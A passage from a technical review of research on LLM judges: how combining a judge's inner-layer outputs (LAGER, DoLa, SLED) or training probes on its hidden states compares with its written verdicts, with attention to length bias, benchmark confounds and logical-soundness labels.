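| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.547 | 0.579 | 0.572 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.528 | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.596 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.518 | 0.464 | 0.610 | 0.611 |

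For LLaMA-3.1-8B, replacing the printed digit with the expected score raises the correlation by 0.052. Combining the layers with equal weights adds another 0.086, and learning the weights adds only 0.005 more. For InternLM3-8B, the expected score adds 0.092, but equal weights then lower the correlation by 0.066, and learned weights raise it to 0.030 above its value with the expected score. Averaged over the six judges, the correlation is 0.436 with the printed digit, 0.460 with the expected score, 0.505 with equal weights and 0.531 with learned weights. Roughly a quarter of the total gain therefore comes from the expected score, and the rest comes from the inner layers and their weights.

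The inner layers help some models much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Learned weights raise the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 over the expected score for Mistral-7B and the two LLaMA judges, and by 0.02 to 0.03 for the other three. On HelpSteer, the dataset that supplied the training ratings, Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with learned weights than with its last layer's expected score (0.443 against 0.447). Lai and colleagues report improvements of up to 7.5 per cent over the best baseline. This matches a rise of 0.075 in Mistral-7B's correlation, averaged over all three benchmarks, with and without reasoning.

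Weights learned on HelpSteer transfer to other datasets, raising InternLM3-8B's correlation from 0.449 to 0.545 on FLASK and from 0.374 to 0.507 on BiGGen Bench. So the reason equal weights don't suit this judge isn't specific to one dataset. Its lowest layers may add noise, or its late updates may be more useful than those of Mistral and LLaMA. The learned weights would help to decide between these explanations.

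Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, the two judges that gain most from inner layers, stand out in the table because their expected scores have a lower Spearman correlation with human scores than their printed digits do. Spearman uses only the ranks of the scores. On Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, the expected score was slightly better than the printed digit for both judges (0.554 against 0.544 for LLaMA-3.3-70B), which suggests that ranking is part of the reason. If a last layer puts nearly all its probability on one digit, many expected scores differ only by tiny amounts. These differences barely affect the Pearson correlation, but they still determine the ranks that Spearman uses.

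Some of the apparent benefit of inner layers may then come from correcting a ranking that the expected score had distorted. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, equal weights improve on the expected score by 0.146 in Spearman but only 0.073 in Pearson. But a good part of the gain remains, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B the gain is slightly larger in Pearson than in Spearman, at 0.101.

The ablation study separates the two ingredients more cleanly, because it also combines the layers without taking an expected score. These are the FLASK results for the two judges that Lai and colleagues included in it:

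| Layers used | Mistral-7B, most probable digit | Mistral-7B, expected score | InternLM3-8B, most probable digit | InternLM3-8B, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.423 | 0.515 |
| All, equal weights | 0.265 | 0.338 | 0.379 | 0.449 |
| All, learned weights | 0.268 | 0.347 | 0.373 | 0.545 |

If one keeps only the most probable digit, combining layers does not help Mistral-7B and makes InternLM3-8B worse. For Mistral-7B on FLASK, neither combining layers nor using the expected score helps alone, but together they raise the correlation by 0.07 to 0.08. The averages above are therefore a little misleading, because they divide the gain into one share for the expected score and another for the inner layers.

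The benefit of combining layers lies in gradations within the same digit, such as the difference between 4.22 and 3.94 in the worked example. If the inner layers held a clearly different judgment that the last layers had replaced, one would expect the combined top digit to change and improve. Averaging may hide a better judgment that only a few layers hold, since some single inner layers did beat the last layer when scored by their most probable digit. But learned weights could have favoured those layers, and the top digit still didn't improve.

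The inner layers added much less when the judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. On FLASK, the gain of learned weights over the expected score fell from 0.091 to 0.014 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 0.147 to 0.058 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Lai and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the judge overconfident and shifts its attention from the answer to its own text. A simpler possibility is that the written reasoning already implies a rating, so the upper layers at the score position mostly copy that rating and less information is lost between them. The method can also replace the reasoning. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 0.472 with equal weights and no reasoning, compared with 0.429 for the digit it printed after reasoning.

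On other tasks, most of the gain comes from the expected score. EQ-Bench asks the judge how strongly a character in a dialogue feels an emotion, and Lai and colleagues used 430 of its items with a scale from 1 to 9. LLaMA-3.1-8B's correlation with the reference ratings rose from 0.478 to 0.652 with the expected score, then to 0.653 when layers were weighted equally and 0.657 with learned weights. The corresponding correlations for Qwen2.5-14B were 0.707, 0.759, 0.758 and 0.763. The expected score may help more here because a nine-point scale gives it more neighbouring digits to use, although the task also differs in other ways.

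Lai and colleagues also used LLaMA-3.1-8B to select the best tenth of about 52,000 training examples, and fine-tuned a second model on each selection. They then measured the second model's win rate, which is how often another AI judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, corrected for length. The win rate was 9.42 per cent when examples were selected by printed digit, 11.50 by expected score, 11.77 by equal weights and 12.65 by learned weights. Selecting the examples with the longest responses gave 11.82. A rule that ignores quality therefore did as well as equal-weight LAGER here, which adds to the suspicion that the layers' scores partly reflect length or polish.

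The adversarial pairs in LLMBar test this more directly. On these pairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram's all-layer average was barely more accurate than the model's final verdicts. The average counts late updates at only a fraction of their strength, so if those updates had overturned correct verdicts from the middle layers, it should have recovered many of them. Averaging also can't have hidden correct verdicts from a few layers, because the untrained reading failed at every layer.

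### Decoding methods that correct the last layer

Some methods for making language models state fewer falsehoods also combine layers, but rest on nearly the opposite assumption. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) assume that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so they subtract an earlier layer's prediction from the last layer's. In their example, the right answer to a question is "Olympia" and the tempting wrong answer is "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same through the layers, while that of "Olympia" rises towards the top, so subtracting an early layer's prediction removes much of the support for "Seattle".

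At every step of the text, DoLa compares the last layer's distribution over the whole vocabulary with those of a set of earlier layers. It picks the layer $M$ that differs most from the last, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance between distributions. Each token then receives the score

$$\log P_L(t) - \log P_M(t)$$

and a softmax over these scores gives the new probabilities. Some very improbable tokens would get high scores merely because an earlier layer thought them more improbable still. DoLa therefore excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability at the last layer.

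In terms of updates, this is close to the reverse of equal weights. If one ignores normalisation again, the difference between the two layers' logits is

$$z_L - z_M = (u_{M+1} + \dots + u_L)\,W_U$$

Subtracting layer $M$ cancels every update up to that layer and leaves later updates at full weight. In the three-layer example, DoLa would subtract layer 1 from layer 3 and exclude "3", whose probability of 0.035 is below the threshold. That leaves "4" and "5" tied, with an expected score of 4.5. The last layer alone gave 4.22 and equal weights gave 3.94, so DoLa raises the rating while equal weighting lowers it.

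DoLa nevertheless improves factual accuracy in many cases. On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B chose the right answer 32.2 per cent of the time with DoLa and 25.6 per cent without. LLaMA-33B's score fell from 31.7 to 30.5 per cent with DoLa, but it improved on two other measures that take all the true and false answers into account. Chuang and colleagues also found that LLaMA-7B's predictions of function words and words copied from the question were mostly fixed by the middle layers, while its predictions of names and dates were still changing in the highest layers.

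These results are compatible with LAGER's, since recalling a capital city is a different task from grading an answer, and DoLa's benchmarks compare options within one question while LAGER's compare ratings across many. But they rule out the general claim that late layers degrade the information in the middle layers. If late updates harm ratings, the cause must be specific to rating or to particular judges.

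*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear regression to a token's logits across the layers and uses it to adjust the next-token probabilities. This improved results by up to 4.9 per cent on TruthfulQA and 7.3 per cent on school mathematics problems. The value of the fitted line at any depth is a weighted sum of the layers' logits. For three layers and a line evaluated at the top layer, the weights are −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6, so the lowest layer has a negative weight here too. LAGER's method does not prevent its learned weights from taking this form.

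*SLED* (2024), short for Self Logits Evolution Decoding, uses the other layers to correct the last one. By contrasting the last layer's logits with those of earlier layers, it estimates a distribution $P_{\text{latent}}$ that is meant to reflect what the model knows. It then moves the last layer's logits a small step towards that estimate:

$$z_L^* = z_L - \alpha\,\nabla_{z_L}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{latent}},\, P_L)$$

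The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the last layer's distribution $P_L$ is from the estimate $P_{\text{latent}}$, and $\alpha$ here is the step size. For a softmax, the gradient is proportional to $P_L - P_{\text{latent}}$, so the step raises the logit of any token whose probability is lower under $P_L$ than under $P_{\text{latent}}$, and lowers the others.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe SLED more simply as a weighted average of all the layers' distributions, which makes it sound like the probability-averaging version of LAGER. In their example, a shop takes 10 per cent off when a customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each. After "6 x 10" the model tends to follow a familiar pattern and write "=", which leaves out the discount. Many intermediate layers predict another "x" instead, and including them leads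 the model to write "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy gains of up to 16 per cent on two difficult datasets, with decoding only about 4 per cent slower than with DoLa.

In the toy-shop example, a middle layer seems to be right where the last layer is wrong, though *SLED* also reports that, on factual questions, the last layer's distribution is closer to the truth than any earlier layer's. Both can be true because combining layers can work better than using the best single layer if the layers make different mistakes. For the same reason, a higher correlation from combining all of a judge's layers doesn't show that the last layer has lost a judgment that an earlier one held. For Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, the layer-by-layer curves are separate evidence of a late drop. For InternLM3-8B, which did better with learned weights but worse with equal ones, the inner layers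 may have corrected some of the last layer's errors without being better judges.

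## Probes trained on a judge's hidden states

Trained probes did much better on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the untrained readings failed at every depth. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe on 50 frozen open-weight judges. The more accurate kind agreed with the human label on 84.6 per cent of these pairs, while the judges' own verdicts agreed on 45.6 per cent. But the better answer in these pairs is usually the shorter one, so a probe could do well by detecting length alone.

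### How the probes work

Each judge had to choose between two answers to a question. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran every pair in both orders and stored the hidden states at the score position. The stated verdicts were right 48.3 per cent of the time, and averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6 per cent. A judge that tends to pick the first answer is right about half the time. Averaging cancels that tendency, so the judge's preference for longer answers shows more clearly.

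The *lens probe* takes one number from each layer, $v_\ell$, which is how strongly the logit lens favours one answer over the other at that depth. A logistic regression combines these numbers:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_\ell w_\ell\, v_\ell\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe has 40 weights and an offset $b$. It resembles LAGER with learned weights, except that its labels come from the benchmark it is tested on.

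The lens probe was right on 75.8 per cent of the adversarial pairs, while a plain average of the layers was right on only 46.1 per cent. Learned weights can make this much difference because they can be negative. Suppose that in a pair where the longer answer is better, layer 15 scores it higher by 1 and layer 30 by 2. In a pair where the longer answer is worse, layer 15 scores it higher by 2 and layer 30 by 1. Each layer alone is right only on the first pair. Subtracting layer 15's margin from layer 30's gives +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, which is right both times. The layers' readings together can therefore contain the right verdict even when no single layer gives it.

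The *residual-stream probe* compresses the hidden states to the 48 directions along which they vary most and fits a logistic regression to those, so it can also use directions that don't affect the verdict's logits. This probe reached 84.6 per cent.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained each probe on four fifths of a benchmark's pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating until every pair had been tested. On LLMBar the lens probe was more accurate than the verdict for all 50 judges, and rerunning with a different random seed changed the average accuracies by at most 1.2 points.

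In a related comparison on LLMBar, a reader labelled "final-only" got 58.2 per cent of the pairs right, and one that also used the middle layers got 73.8. The middle layers therefore add information to what the last layer's logits contain. Mukherjee and Sitaram's benchmark table doesn't show whether a probe on the last hidden state would do as well, because it gives only one accuracy for the residual-stream probe, not one for each layer.

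### Does the probe just prefer short answers?

A rule that always picks the shorter answer gets 79.9 per cent of the adversarial pairs right. If a judge always chose the longer answer, a probe could match that accuracy just by reversing the judge's verdicts. The lens probe scores lower than this rule and the residual-stream probe scores about five points higher, so neither accuracy shows by itself that the probe detected anything about the quality of the answers.

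To answer this objection, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They used linear regression to remove the part of each probe's inputs that these features could predict, then trained the probe on the remainder. The residual-stream probe then scored 68.6 per cent and the lens probe 61.0. As a control, they trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels, which gave 50.7 and 50.0 per cent.

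On a subset of pairs balanced for length, where picking the shorter answer no longer helps, the probe scored 68.4 per cent and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2 per cent. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because length can't raise or lower either score much.

These controls make it very unlikely that the probes learned only length. They also reduce the result considerably, leaving a little over half of the residual-stream probe's margin over chance once surface features are removed. That figure could still be too high, because a linear regression removes only linear traces of length, and the worse answers in a benchmark built by a set procedure may share traits that none of the nine features captures. It could also be too low, because length predicts the label so well here that removing it may also remove some real information about quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that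 the signal remains after they remove the surface features they measured.

The 50 judges also aren't 50 independent tests. Six of them are Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, which probably behave alike in many ways. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore grouped the judges into 21 families and resampled whole families instead of single judges. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the lens probe's gain over the stated verdict fell only from 11.7 to 10.8 points (95 per cent interval 8.9 to 12.7), and it was positive in every family. Resampling by family accounts for similarity among the judges, but all of them were still tested on the same items. If LLMBar's pairs have some hidden regularity, all 50 probes could learn it.

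### When a probe helps

The gains vary greatly between the eight benchmarks, and Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a simple way to predict them. Their *surface-confound score* is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers. A score of 50 per cent means that length does not help predict the human label. Computing the score requires some labels but no access to the judge.

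| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Stated verdict | Verdict averaged over orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
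| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

All values are percentages, averaged over the 50 judges. The rank correlation between the surface-confound score and the lens probe's gain over the stated verdict is 0.90. Dropping any single benchmark leaves it between 0.86 and 0.96, and the scores from one run correlate at 0.95 with the gains in the second run.

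Averaging the verdict over both orders, which requires no probe or labels, accounts for 4.8 of the 11.7 points of average gain. The lens probe adds the other 6.9, and more than four fifths of that comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, the probe beats the order-averaged verdict by only 1.5 points on average. It does slightly worse than that verdict on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts the label.

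Mukherjee and Sitaram take the correlation to mean that probes help where surface cues mislead the judge. But the surface-confound score measures how well length predicts the *label*, not whether length misleads the judge. If longer answers were better, the score would be just as high, even though a judge that preferred long answers would do well. A probe that had only learned to use length would also gain most where length is most informative, so the correlation fits the objection as well as their account. Correlating the score with the gain that remains after removing surface features, across all eight benchmarks, would help distinguish the two explanations.

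The practical benefits follow the same pattern. For setting aside the verdicts most likely to be wrong, the probe's confidence worked well on LLMBar, while the judge's own confidence was worse than useless. On HH-RLHF the judge's confidence was the better guide. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters to prefer better answers. On 80 test pairs from LLMBar, it chose correctly 46.3 per cent of the time after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7 per cent after training on the probe's labels and 82.5 per cent after training on human labels.

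Hidden states may contain information about the preference even when the gain is near zero. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) also used HH-RLHF, which consists of conversations with two possible final replies. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, processed each conversation but wasn't asked for a verdict. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs picked the preferred reply 61.5 per cent of the time, and a small nonlinear network reached 64.9 per cent. Picking the longer reply gave 51.8 per cent. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes reached only about 56 per cent on this collection. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a probe trained on more pairs may well detect a weak signal that one trained on fewer would miss.

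Kirin's study also shows how easily a probe's accuracy can mislead. An earlier version reported 95.2 per cent for a nonlinear probe, but the preferred reply always came first in that test, and the probe had learned to favour the first reply. The same version reported 84.5 per cent for a linear probe that was tested on rows from its own training pairs. Kirin has withdrawn both figures. Mukherjee and Sitaram average over both orders, which protects their results against the first of these errors.

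### The null result on single ratings

All eight benchmarks compare pairs of answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that reading a judge's internals should bring no advantage when the judge rates one answer at a time, because there is no comparison for differences in length or position to bias. They tested this prediction on Samiksha and Pariksha, the two Indian-language benchmarks on which the best inner layer had no advantage over the last. A trained probe did no better, and its scores had an average correlation with human scores of 0.017 on Samiksha and −0.053 on Pariksha.

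The result matched the prediction, but almost any theory would have predicted it, because the judges' emitted scores were also unrelated to the human scores. The probe's failure adds little evidence, since 80 labelled answers are very few for finding a weak direction among thousands. The premise is also doubtful, because a judge that favours long answers can give them higher ratings even when it rates answers one at a time. This would lower its correlation with human ratings, just as length bias lowers its accuracy on pairs.

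LAGER is a counterexample, because Lai and colleagues found gains from using inner layers when judges rated single answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that reading a judge's hidden states should help whenever the error arises at the output stage. Such errors can come from surface cues or badly calibrated digit probabilities.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that a Llama judge's expected scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, varied little between answers, while those of Qwen judges varied much more. In Lai and colleagues' results, the two LLaMA judges gained far more from the inner layers than Qwen2.5-14B did. We would expect this if the inner layers mainly helped judges whose final probabilities barely distinguish between answers, but the two studies used different data, and the match could be a coincidence.

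The reconciliation is a plausible but only partly convincing explanation of LAGER's gains. The surface-confound account predicted no gain for single ratings, but Lai and colleagues found one, so the explanation needs a second cause. Because there is a measure for only one of the two causes, it's hard to see which result would count against the theory. A better test would use judges whose emitted ratings already agree moderately with human ones. BiGGen Bench would suit this test, and both studies used it, though Mukherjee and Sitaram did so for other analyses.

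### Does a probe's accuracy fall in the last layers?

If late layers erase a judgment, a probe should find it in the middle of the network and lose it towards the end. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, trained probes at every layer. They used a method based on *contrast pairs*. The model reads the same two texts twice, once followed by a statement that Choice 1 is better and once by a statement that Choice 2 is better. The researchers take the hidden state at the last token of each version, subtract the average state for that version, and give the difference to the probe:

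$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\tilde h^{(1)} - \tilde h^{(2)})\big)$$

Anything the two versions share cancels out, and subtracting the averages removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. The remainder should mainly reflect whether the statement fits the texts.

The supervised probe learns $w$ from human labels. The unsupervised probe sets $w$ to the direction along which the differences vary most, so it needs labels at most to decide which end of that direction means "better". Its results are valuable evidence because it can't have learned the grading task from labels. Maiya and colleagues compared the unsupervised probe with ordinary prompting, averaged over both orders, on six datasets and four model families from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The probe did better in all but one case, the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Supervised probes often did better still.

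On MT-Bench, the accuracy of the supervised probes rose smoothly until 40 to 50 per cent of the way through the network. The F1 score of the unsupervised probes (a measure that combines precision and recall) jumped from about 0.5 to about 0.8 at some point in the first half. Both kinds then kept their best performance through the last layer. The late layers had therefore not erased the information the probes used, so the judgment looks unread, in the terms of the toy judge.

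The conclusion is weaker because Maiya and colleagues read the hidden state at the token that names the choice, which the prompt already supplies. At that position, the last layers are predicting the next token rather than the verdict. The researchers suggest that their probes may detect the model's belief in a statement it has just read, which could differ from what it uses to choose an answer. When they removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at every layer, the judges' F1 scores on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03, so the verdicts didn't depend on that direction alone.

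Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the judge writes a verdict. Their judges decide whether an answer to a science question satisfies a single criterion. They trained a linear probe at each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. On held-out questions, macro-F1 rose from 0.738 at layer 1 to 0.833 at layer 16, then stayed between 0.828 and 0.841 and was 0.833 at the last layer. On the questions used to choose the layer, it fell from 0.836 to 0.817 by the last layer, but that drop is small compared with the gap between the probe and the judge's written verdict, which scored 0.443.

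For this judge, the last hidden state still held nearly everything that the best linear probe could find. The evidence comes from one small model, and others might show a decline. But it can show whether the last hidden state loses information, which LAGER's curves could not, because it compares a middle layer with a probe on the last layer instead of with the last layer's logits.

### Written verdicts, log-probabilities and probes

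Xie and colleagues also compared three ways to read a verdict from the same judge at four sizes: the "Yes" or "No" it wrote, the difference between the log-probabilities of those two words (with a positive value counted as "Yes"), and the linear probe. They used the science questions and PointRubric, a collection of general prompts with four answers each that they built to cover a wide range of quality. The table gives macro-F1 for the science questions and weighted accuracy for PointRubric.

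| Judge | Science: written | Science: log-probability | Science: probe | PointRubric: written | PointRubric: log-probability | PointRubric: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

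The probe did best at every size, but its lead shrank as the judges grew. On PointRubric, the 8-billion-parameter judge's log-probabilities came within 0.007 of the probe. For the 4-billion-parameter judge on the science questions, log-probabilities, which require no labels, closed about two thirds of the gap between the written verdict and the probe. So for larger judges, much of the apparent loss happens after the last hidden state is converted to logits.

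The labels came from GPT-4o, so the table measures agreement with a larger model, not with people. In an audit of 600 PointRubric decisions, a human annotator's agreement with GPT-4o was 90.9 per cent, with important criteria weighted more heavily.

A bias towards "Yes" may explain much of the small judges' poor results. On the science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge wrongly wrote "Yes" in 33.7 per cent of all decisions and "No" in only 4.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues chose the probe's threshold on separate development questions to maximise macro-F1, while fixing the threshold for log-probabilities at zero. Adjusting the log-probability threshold too might have closed some of the gap, but the comparison doesn't include that control.

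A probe at layer 1 scored 0.738, far above the written verdict of the complete judge, although the model has hardly begun to process the answer after a single layer. The probe probably relied on shallow features of the text. Each science question came with a reference answer and one written by Qwen3-4B, so a probe that recognised the source of an answer could predict many of the labels. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other models to the test set, the probe that had scored 0.835 fell to 0.741. It still scored far above the written verdict, which fell to 0.394, but some of the probe's original accuracy may have come from how the data was assembled.

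### What the labels contribute

Comparing a probe with a verdict is uneven, because only the probe is fitted to labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested what LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, could do with the same number of labels. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the verdicts averaged 55.0 per cent, the probe 63.4 with 256 labels, and LoRA 72.4 with 256 labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF the probe did worse than the untouched verdict, at 59.2 per cent against 66.7. With 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, the probe beat a full fine-tuning run by 75.3 to 65.9 per cent, but Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't tune that run's settings and don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

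In Xie and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts on PointRubric from 0.518 to 0.902, above the probe's 0.875. On the science questions, the probe still scored higher, at 0.835 against the fine-tuned judge's 0.708. Training on labels can therefore greatly improve the output too, and a probe's lead over an untrained judge's verdicts reflects both the judgment already in the hidden states and what the probe learned from the labels.

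A probe that reads a judgment of quality should also work on new material, but Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did not. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. If this loss is relative to the judge's verdict, like most of the gains they report, the probe was right on fewer than 40 per cent of the pairs. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the probe had learned a cue that favours the wrong answer on RewardBench 2, and length is an obvious candidate. In eight tests, they trained a probe on all benchmarks but one, and it beat the verdict on the omitted benchmark only once. A probe trained on several pooled datasets gained three points on a new one.

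Moving a probe between judges worked a little better. A lens probe trained on 49 judges and applied to the fiftieth beat that judge's verdicts by 7.7 points on LLMBar. It did worse than the judge's verdicts by 0.7 points on JudgeBench and 3.1 on RewardBench 2. Mukherjee and Sitaram say that this pattern follows the surface-confound score, but RewardBench 2 has the highest score, so by their explanation the probe should have gained there.

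Other probes transferred better. Xie and colleagues' probe for science criteria scored 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria. Maiya and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.1 70B across their six datasets. The supervised probes' F1 scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 on datasets they hadn't been trained on, while the unsupervised probes did almost equally well whichever dataset they had been fitted on.

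Maiya and colleagues also trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones, so the probes could not learn from adversarial labels that the better-looking answer is usually worse. The probes lost accuracy, but on all but one of the adversarial subsets they lost much less than prompting did. This is better evidence of a judgment missing from the verdict than the 84.6 per cent that Mukherjee and Sitaram obtained by training on the adversarial pairs.

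## Whether hidden states track logical soundness, and how stably

Human preferences depend on correctness, tone, length and formatting, so a probe that predicts them may rely on any of these. Problems in mathematics and logic allow a narrower test, because a solution either follows from the question or it doesn't. Four studies have looked for this difference in a model's hidden states, but their definitions of a sound solution vary.

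### Three labels for one solution

Suppose a problem reads: "Three bags hold 8 marbles each. Anna gives half of the marbles away, then finds 5. How many does she have?" A model answers: "3 × 8 = 26. Half of 26 is 13. 13 + 5 = 17." The first and third steps are false, but the errors cancel, so the final answer of 17 is correct.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, label a solution by its final answer alone, so they would count the marble solution as correct. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, label individual steps, so they would count "3 × 8 = 26" and "13 + 5 = 17" as wrong and "Half of 26 is 13" as valid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rate each solution's *logicality* from 1 to 5, meaning how far its inferences and arithmetic follow valid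 rules. The marble solution would probably get a 3, which allows small mistakes in partly sound reasoning, or a 2, which means several errors that materially affect the solution.

Grading by the final answer can also mark sound reasoning as wrong. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, Gulati and Wunder's matching rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so a flawless solution that ends in one form counts as an error if the reference answer uses the other.

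### Probes against written scores

Li and colleagues' method, INSPECTOR, trains probes to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings from the hidden states of much smaller models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answered questions from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science). DeepSeek-V3 rated the answers on five aspects: logicality, factuality, fluency, informativeness and semantic consistency (faithfulness to the facts in the problem). Four small judge models then processed the same answers with a prompt for each aspect.

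The researchers pooled the hidden states at every layer in five ways, including averaging over all tokens and keeping only the last token's. They compressed the result to 50 numbers, added a few summary statistics and fitted simple classifiers. Then they searched for the best combination of layers, pooling method and classifier. The table gives the logicality results for the binary task of separating ratings of 4 and 5 from lower ones. The measure is weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for high and low ratings, weighted by how common each is.

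| Judge | GSM8K: written | GSM8K: probe | MATH: written | MATH: probe | GPQA: written | GPQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.520 | 0.788 | 0.499 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.431 | 0.650 | 0.455 | 0.788 | 0.744 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.615 | 0.728 | 0.513 | 0.837 | 0.633 | 0.745 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.292 | 0.684 | 0.648 | 0.798 | 0.588 | 0.807 |

A judge that always answered "low" would score between 0.45 and 0.47 here, and several written verdicts scored barely higher. The probes did better in all twelve comparisons. On the full scale from 1 to 5, the probes scored between 0.47 and 0.65, while the written ratings scored between 0.10 and 0.26, about as well as random guessing.

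The test sets are very small. DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave a 4 for logicality, so Li and colleagues cut every other rating level down to the same number of answers. That left 130 answers from GSM8K, 490 from MATH and 155 from GPQA, and they tested on a fifth of each. One answer accounts for nearly four percentage points in the 26-answer GSM8K test set, so Qwen3-0.6B's gain of 11 points there comes to about three answers. The MATH results are more reliable, with gains of 15 to 33 points on 98 answers.

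A high score also means agreement with DeepSeek-V3 rather than with a person who checked the reasoning. The aspects overlap. The example in the factuality prompt gives the lowest rating to a solution that computes 48/2 as 20, an error that should also lower its logicality rating. The logicality probes may therefore detect wrong arithmetic more than invalid inference.

One of the paper's examples, a fully correct solution to a problem about two workers climbing ladders, suggests where a written verdict can go wrong. DeepSeek-V3 and the probe on Qwen3-1.7B both rated the solution's logicality 5. Qwen3-1.7B's written evaluation described the arithmetic as correct and all inferences as valid, but gave a 3 because the solution converted feet to inches separately for each worker. The model had evidently identified the reasoning as sound and then misapplied the scale. The researchers selected this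 single case, but it shows that a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean the late layers erased a judgment.

### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Li and colleagues explain the gap with the *semantic capacity asymmetry hypothesis*, which states that accurate evaluation requires much less semantic capacity than generation. They argue that generation requires planning over long stretches of text, while evaluation mostly requires spotting errors already represented in the intermediate states. If so, a small model's hidden states can support a good evaluation even if its generated output is poor.

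This would explain why the probes did only slightly better with larger judges. On MATH, the logicality probe scored 0.788 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.798 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But a probe that relied on simple features of the text would also work about equally well at every model size.

The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the failure that motivated it. A rating is one token long, and the prompt that Li and colleagues used for probing asks for only the score, so a wrong rating isn't a failure to plan a long text. A bias towards certain digits, or poor use of the scale as in the ladder example, would explain the failure at least as well. Ruling these out would require comparing the probes with the digit probabilities at the last layer, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

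### Probes against the judge's final probabilities

Gulati and Wunder made nearly this comparison for final answers. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved the problems in GSM8K and MATH, then judged their own solutions with "YES" or "NO". The baseline is the share of probability that the model's output gives to "YES" at the score position:

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{P(\text{"YES"})}{P(\text{"YES"}) + P(\text{"NO"})}$$

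The probe reads attention heads, the units that do a layer's attention in parallel, at the same position. Gulati and Wunder kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data, trained five small neural networks on them, and averaged the networks' outputs. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

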